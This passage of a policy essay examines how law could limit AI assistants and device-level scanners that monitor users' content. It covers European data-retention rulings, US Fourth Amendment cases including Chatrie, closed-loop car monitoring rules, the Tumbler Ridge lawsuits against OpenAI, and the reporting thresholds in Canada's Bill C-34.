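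The ruling was unlikely to change much in Russia, which had already left the European human rights system, but it still matters in the 46 countries that remain, including Britain. The court objected to burdening everybody to reach a few suspects. That objection applies just as well to a scanner on every phone, even though a government could argue that an agent reading the screen leaves the encryption intact. Ofcom makes roughly the same argument about hash matching.

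European courts have also relaxed limits they set themselves. The clearest example is a series of cases at the EU's Court of Justice about laws that require phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, brought two of these cases.

| Judgment | What the court decided |
| --- | --- |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down an EU law that required companies to keep everybody's records |
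| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Governments may not require this for everybody, even to fight serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | They may require it for everybody's IP addresses, to fight serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | They may require it for everybody's IP addresses to fight crime in general, under strict conditions |

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. The 2024 case concerned a French agency that warns people whose connections were used to share pirated films and music. For most of them, the maximum penalty is a €1,500 fine. In under four years, a measure the court had reserved for serious crime became available against illegal downloads.

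The court reasoned that some online offences would otherwise go unpunished, because the IP address may be the only clue. This follow-the-harm argument persuaded judges who had spent a decade limiting surveillance. Under the court's conditions, companies must store the addresses separately from other data so that nobody can use them to build a picture of a person's life, and the agency needs approval from a court or independent body before it links a name to repeated infringements that could reveal such a picture. The ruling still permits less than the law the court struck down in 2014, but it goes beyond the "serious crime" limit that applied in 2020.

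The earlier rulings changed what governments do. Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog article describes a 2012 Swedish law that allowed police agencies to approve their own access to phone records. The government argued that courts were less suited to the decision because intelligence work had no opposing sides. After the *Tele2* judgment, Sweden gave the decision to prosecutors in 2019. Naarttijärvi calls this a step in the right direction but doubts that prosecutors are independent enough. He also credits the EU court with finally making Swedish legislators drop their claim that phone records reveal much less than the conversations themselves.

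### Why American law treats companies differently

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. It binds only the government and people acting for it, so a company that decides on its own to search its customers' files can give the police what it finds without violating the amendment.

Federal law requires providers to report CSAM they know about but explicitly does not require them to look for it. Most courts have therefore treated providers' searches as private rather than government searches. Each company decides how much to search. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC and Google made about 1.47 million.

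A legal duty to search devices could make the resulting evidence inadmissible. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that private railways gave their staff under federal regulations. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to tests the regulations merely authorised, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. If Congress ordered phone makers to scan every device, defendants would argue that the makers had become agents of the government and had searched them without a warrant. If judges then excluded the evidence, some child abusers could go free, so even supporters of wide monitoring have reason to be careful about making it compulsory.

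Police may also need a warrant to examine material that a company reports voluntarily. In 2021 a federal appeals court on the west coast ruled that an officer needed one to open four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them. Another appeals court had accepted a similar search the year before. Human review therefore matters legally as well as practically, because the police have a stronger legal position when they read only what a company's reviewers have already read. A model's classification of a conversation as dangerous is also weaker grounds for opening it than an exact match with a known file.

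#### The *Chatrie* decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with data that the police demand from a company. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google first provided locations without names. The police then narrowed the list in two steps and obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

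The court held that obtaining his location data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours and he had turned on the feature that recorded it. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. The majority answered that people do not surrender their private records to the government by doing ordinary things on a phone. According to CyberScoop, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that technological change should not shrink what people could reasonably expect to keep private from the state.

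This reasoning seems to cover a device-level assistant. The court compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. An assistant reads these same things, so the police would probably need a warrant to demand its logs.

But the decision has limits. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that the justices did not decide whether a geofence warrant can be valid, and that Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant. Other courts still apply the third-party doctrine to digital records. The lawyer Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Chatrie* also does not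 stop a company from volunteering a conversation to police, which is how OpenAI's referrals work.

The case is also an example of function creep that a company ended by changing its technology. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, before the court ruled, it moved the location records from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

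The federal Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of email and similar services to voluntarily disclose what their customers write, but allows disclosure to the government if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear how the Act applies to a chatbot, which is itself one side of the conversation. In a privacy suit over sharing data with third parties, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting terms that allow it to disclose prompts, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept that argument widely, a company could permit itself a great deal by rewriting its terms.

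### Rules for one device or one dataset

Some of the firmest limits are in laws about a single technology. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires new cars to warn drowsy or distracted drivers, which in practice often means pointing a camera at the driver's face. Under the same regulation, the system must work in a "closed loop", may not continuously record or keep more data than its purpose requires, and must delete the data immediately after processing. Third parties may never have access to the data.

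A law on grooming warnings could copy these sentences almost word for word. A phone could then read a child's messages and warn the child, but the maker, the parents and the police would receive nothing. The rule fixes who receives the data and how long the system keeps it. Only new legislation could remove the rule, whereas Apple could have changed its promises about photo scanning on its own.

A closed-loop monitor cannot call for help, so in cars the EU leaves that to a second system with its own law. Since 2018, new car models have had to include eCall, which contacts the emergency services after a serious crash and sends the car's location. eCall may not track the car constantly in normal use. Because the two systems are separate, a camera that watches for tired drivers never needs a connection to the emergency services.

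The driver-monitoring rule is still largely untested, because distraction warnings became compulsory for all new cars only in July 2026 and police and insurers have had little time to ask for exceptions. The rule applies only to the warning system, so a carmaker can install a separate cabin camera under ordinary privacy law.

Singapore's 2021 statute on contact-tracing data is a model for limiting police use of such data. It overrides any other written law, including the general police powers that had allowed access to TraceTogether data. Officials could use the data only for contact tracing or to investigate seven listed categories of serious crime. Anyone who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. The statute also required the government to delete the data when the system was no longer needed.

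The police had made no more requests by April 2022, which may show that the limit worked or only that the data was not very useful to detectives. A similar law for assistants would have to be in place before the first police request, to avoid a broken promise like the one that made Singapore's law necessary. It would also have to last much longer, because the use of assistants, unlike the pandemic, is not expected to end.

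### Expiry dates, audits, published counts and notice

A law can make a monitor easier to control without deciding exactly what it may look for. One way is to give a power an expiry date, so that legislators must vote again to keep it. Expiry dates have had mixed results. A section of the US Patriot Act that let the authorities demand business records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress renewed it several times and it lapsed only in March 2020. For some of those years, the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, so the public debated renewal without knowing the most important fact. The EU likewise extended its scanning exemption without knowing how often the scanning was wrong. Legislators could improve on this by making a power end automatically unless the government first publishes specified figures.

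Independent audits could supply those figures, but only if the auditor can obtain the records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October 2026 the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A judge may find that the commissioner asked for too much, but if a regulator with legal powers has to go to court for documents, an auditor invited by the company should not expect to see everything.

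Counts of AI referrals would take little effort to publish and would have resolved several questions about OpenAI's referrals. American wiretapping law is a good model. Since 1968 it has required annual reports that list, for each wiretap, the type of crime, the number of people overheard, the cost, and the arrests and convictions that followed. A similar report on AI referrals would give the number of conversations that reviewers read, how many they passed on, and how many the police found to be harmless. The last figure would have to come from the police, since companies seldom learn what happened.

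The same wiretapping law also requires a judge to notify the people named in the order, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though the judge can postpone this. In the section of its policy on government demands, OpenAI similarly promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or telling them could be dangerous, and to notify them later if a gag order expires. That section doesn't mention referrals that OpenAI makes itself.

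Warning a potential attacker in advance would be foolish, but telling a harmless person about the referral three months later would be much less risky and would let people like the Brazilian farmer complain about missing context. The police might still object during a long investigation, so a judge could allow delays, as with wiretaps. Without some form of notice, most people would learn about a mistaken referral only if officers came to see them.

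### The lawsuits after Tumbler Ridge

Law can also push companies towards wider monitoring. In April 2026, seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI in the United States over its decision not to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' main allegation, which is that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", the safety team recommended telling the police, and the company's leaders overruled the team to protect OpenAI's reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, rejected the claim that its people do not put safety first and denied that Chris Lehane, whom the plaintiffs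 blame for the decision, was involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with an AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and asked to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge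 shooting lawsuits*).

American law does not usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case in which a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist has a duty to protect the intended victim. The state later limited this duty to cases involving a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable person. A therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn that person and the police.

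A court could extend the same idea to AI companies. The plaintiffs have a sympathetic case because they say OpenAI's staff had already judged the user dangerous. A ruling limited to those facts would not require OpenAI to read more conversations. It could even discourage the company from reading them, since it would not learn of threats in conversations it hadn't read.

Juries would decide each case after an attack, when the warning signs look obvious, so a company's lawyers would probably advise it to report anything that might look bad later. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advertisement by a law firm that represents plaintiffs, asks whether OpenAI considered the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. It also cites OpenAI's explanation that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.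 That explanation sounds weak after eight deaths, but such distress would be far more common than a massacre.

Some evidence suggests that duties to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that imposing a mandatory duty to warn on therapists increased homicides by 5% in American states that did so, perhaps because patients became less willing to talk or therapists less willing to treat them. This is one estimate about a different profession, and homicide rates change for many reasons. But it is consistent with the finding that teenagers and abuse survivors hold back when they expect someone to report what they say.

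### Canada's bill and the duty to report

After the shooting, the attorney general of British Columbia asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code so that AI could be held to account (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a bill the government had already introduced (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

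The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would regulate large social media services and chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee them. Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not directly order companies to report dangerous users.

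This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it requires only suspicion of a risk, not imminent danger. Existing rules elsewhere vary just as much.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Must the danger be imminent? | Is a report compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's policy, April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | No |
| US Stored Communications Act | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | In effect, yes | No, but the Act permits it |
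| California's rule for therapists | A serious threat of violence against an identifiable person | No | Warning the victim and the police is one way to meet the duty |
| EU Digital Services Act, article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | No | Yes, for services that store users' content |
| Bill C-34, section 17 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | No | No, but guidelines would say when a company should report |

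The European duty already exists, but legislators had social networks and web hosts in mind. It is uncertain how far the duty applies to private chats with an assistant.

Section 12 of Bill C-34 does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, except that regulations may require technology to stop people from uploading child sexual abuse material. The bill's duties on social media services do not extend to private messages. The Commission must take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

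The bill's rule against compulsory searching does not seem to cover suicidal thoughts, because they are not among its seven types of "harmful content". Yet section 51 would make a chatbot interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The chatbot can do this only if something checks every message for those signs. The intervention is gentle, since the bill does not send the user to the police, but a company that has built a detector for section 51 could also use its results for referrals under section 17 at almost no extra cost.

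The bill fits a device-level agent awkwardly. It defines a chatbot as a service that communicates over the internet and can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. That would include ChatGPT but perhaps not a model that runs entirely on a phone. Section 51 applies to what a user expresses "on the service", so it would probably not cover a text from the user's brother that the agent reads. Section 17 is worded more loosely and refers to content that exists on a regulated service. If an agent copied the brother's message to its maker's servers, the Commission's guidelines might apply to a private message that the bill does not cover in the app where he sent it.

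Section 58 would improve the public record by requiring chatbot companies to tell the Commission their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, along with the number of notifications, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. Section 58 would not require companies to report false alarms or what the police found.

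Under the bill, a social media company must tell users what it did about flagged content, but section 36 forbids it to mention any report to the police. The ban has no time limit. The bill's chapter on chatbots does not contain the same ban, so OpenAI could still choose to tell ChatGPT users about a report to the police.

Critics focus on how much the bill leaves undecided. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 important decisions that it hands to the cabinet or to a commission that does not exist yet. One is the rule for notifying the police, which the Commission could change without a vote in Parliament. The digital-rights group OpenMedia wants a more independent Commission and safety plans that protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). AI safety advocates called the bill a good first step but want more, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI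 bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

### American attempts to extend reporting

In the United States, the duty to report CSAM has been a template for other proposed duties. In 2015 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed that internet companies report any terrorist activity they knew about. Opponents said companies would report too much because terrorism is hard to define, and the proposal failed. A later bill, named after a teenager who died after taking a pill containing fentanyl, would have required companies to report certain drug offences to the Drug Enforcement Administration. A Senate committee approved it in 2023, but the full Senate did not vote on it.

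In 2024, Congress extended the original duty through the REPORT Act, which added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to what companies must report, and lengthened the time they must keep reported material from 90 days to a year. Both new reporting categories cover crimes against children, and Congress added them openly. The failed bills would have extended the duty to quite different harms. The American record therefore gives some support to the view that legislatures can refuse to widen a monitor's scope, at least when the new harm is harder to define than the old one.

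### Arguments for and against a duty

The best argument for a legal duty to report threats is that companies already decide when to report them, with little outside control. A statute could set one threshold for all companies, after a debate that includes both privacy groups and victims' families. It could also require companies to publish figures and allow appeals. Executives would no longer have to weigh a stranger's life against their company's reputation, as the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's leaders of doing.

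Opponents answer that a duty usually carries a penalty for only one kind of mistake. If a company risks a fine for missing a threat but nothing for reporting a joke, it will report many jokes. The police would then spend their time on harmless people, as in the example of the loose threshold, where only about 8% of reports were correct even after careful review. In the United States, a duty that effectively forced companies to search could also endanger prosecutions.

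The effect of a duty to report depends on how it is worded. A duty that applies only when an employee has read a conversation and concluded that someone is in serious danger would have covered the case the plaintiffs describe, and it would add few reports about harmless people. But it would be less effective against a company that avoids reading conversations. A duty based on what a company "should have known" would cover that company too, but it would give every maker of an assistant a legal reason to examine more of the data its assistant receives.

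Canada's Parliament could still write the threshold for telling the police into Bill C-34, so that lowering it would take another vote. On 5 December 2026 the parliamentary committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, and the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill.
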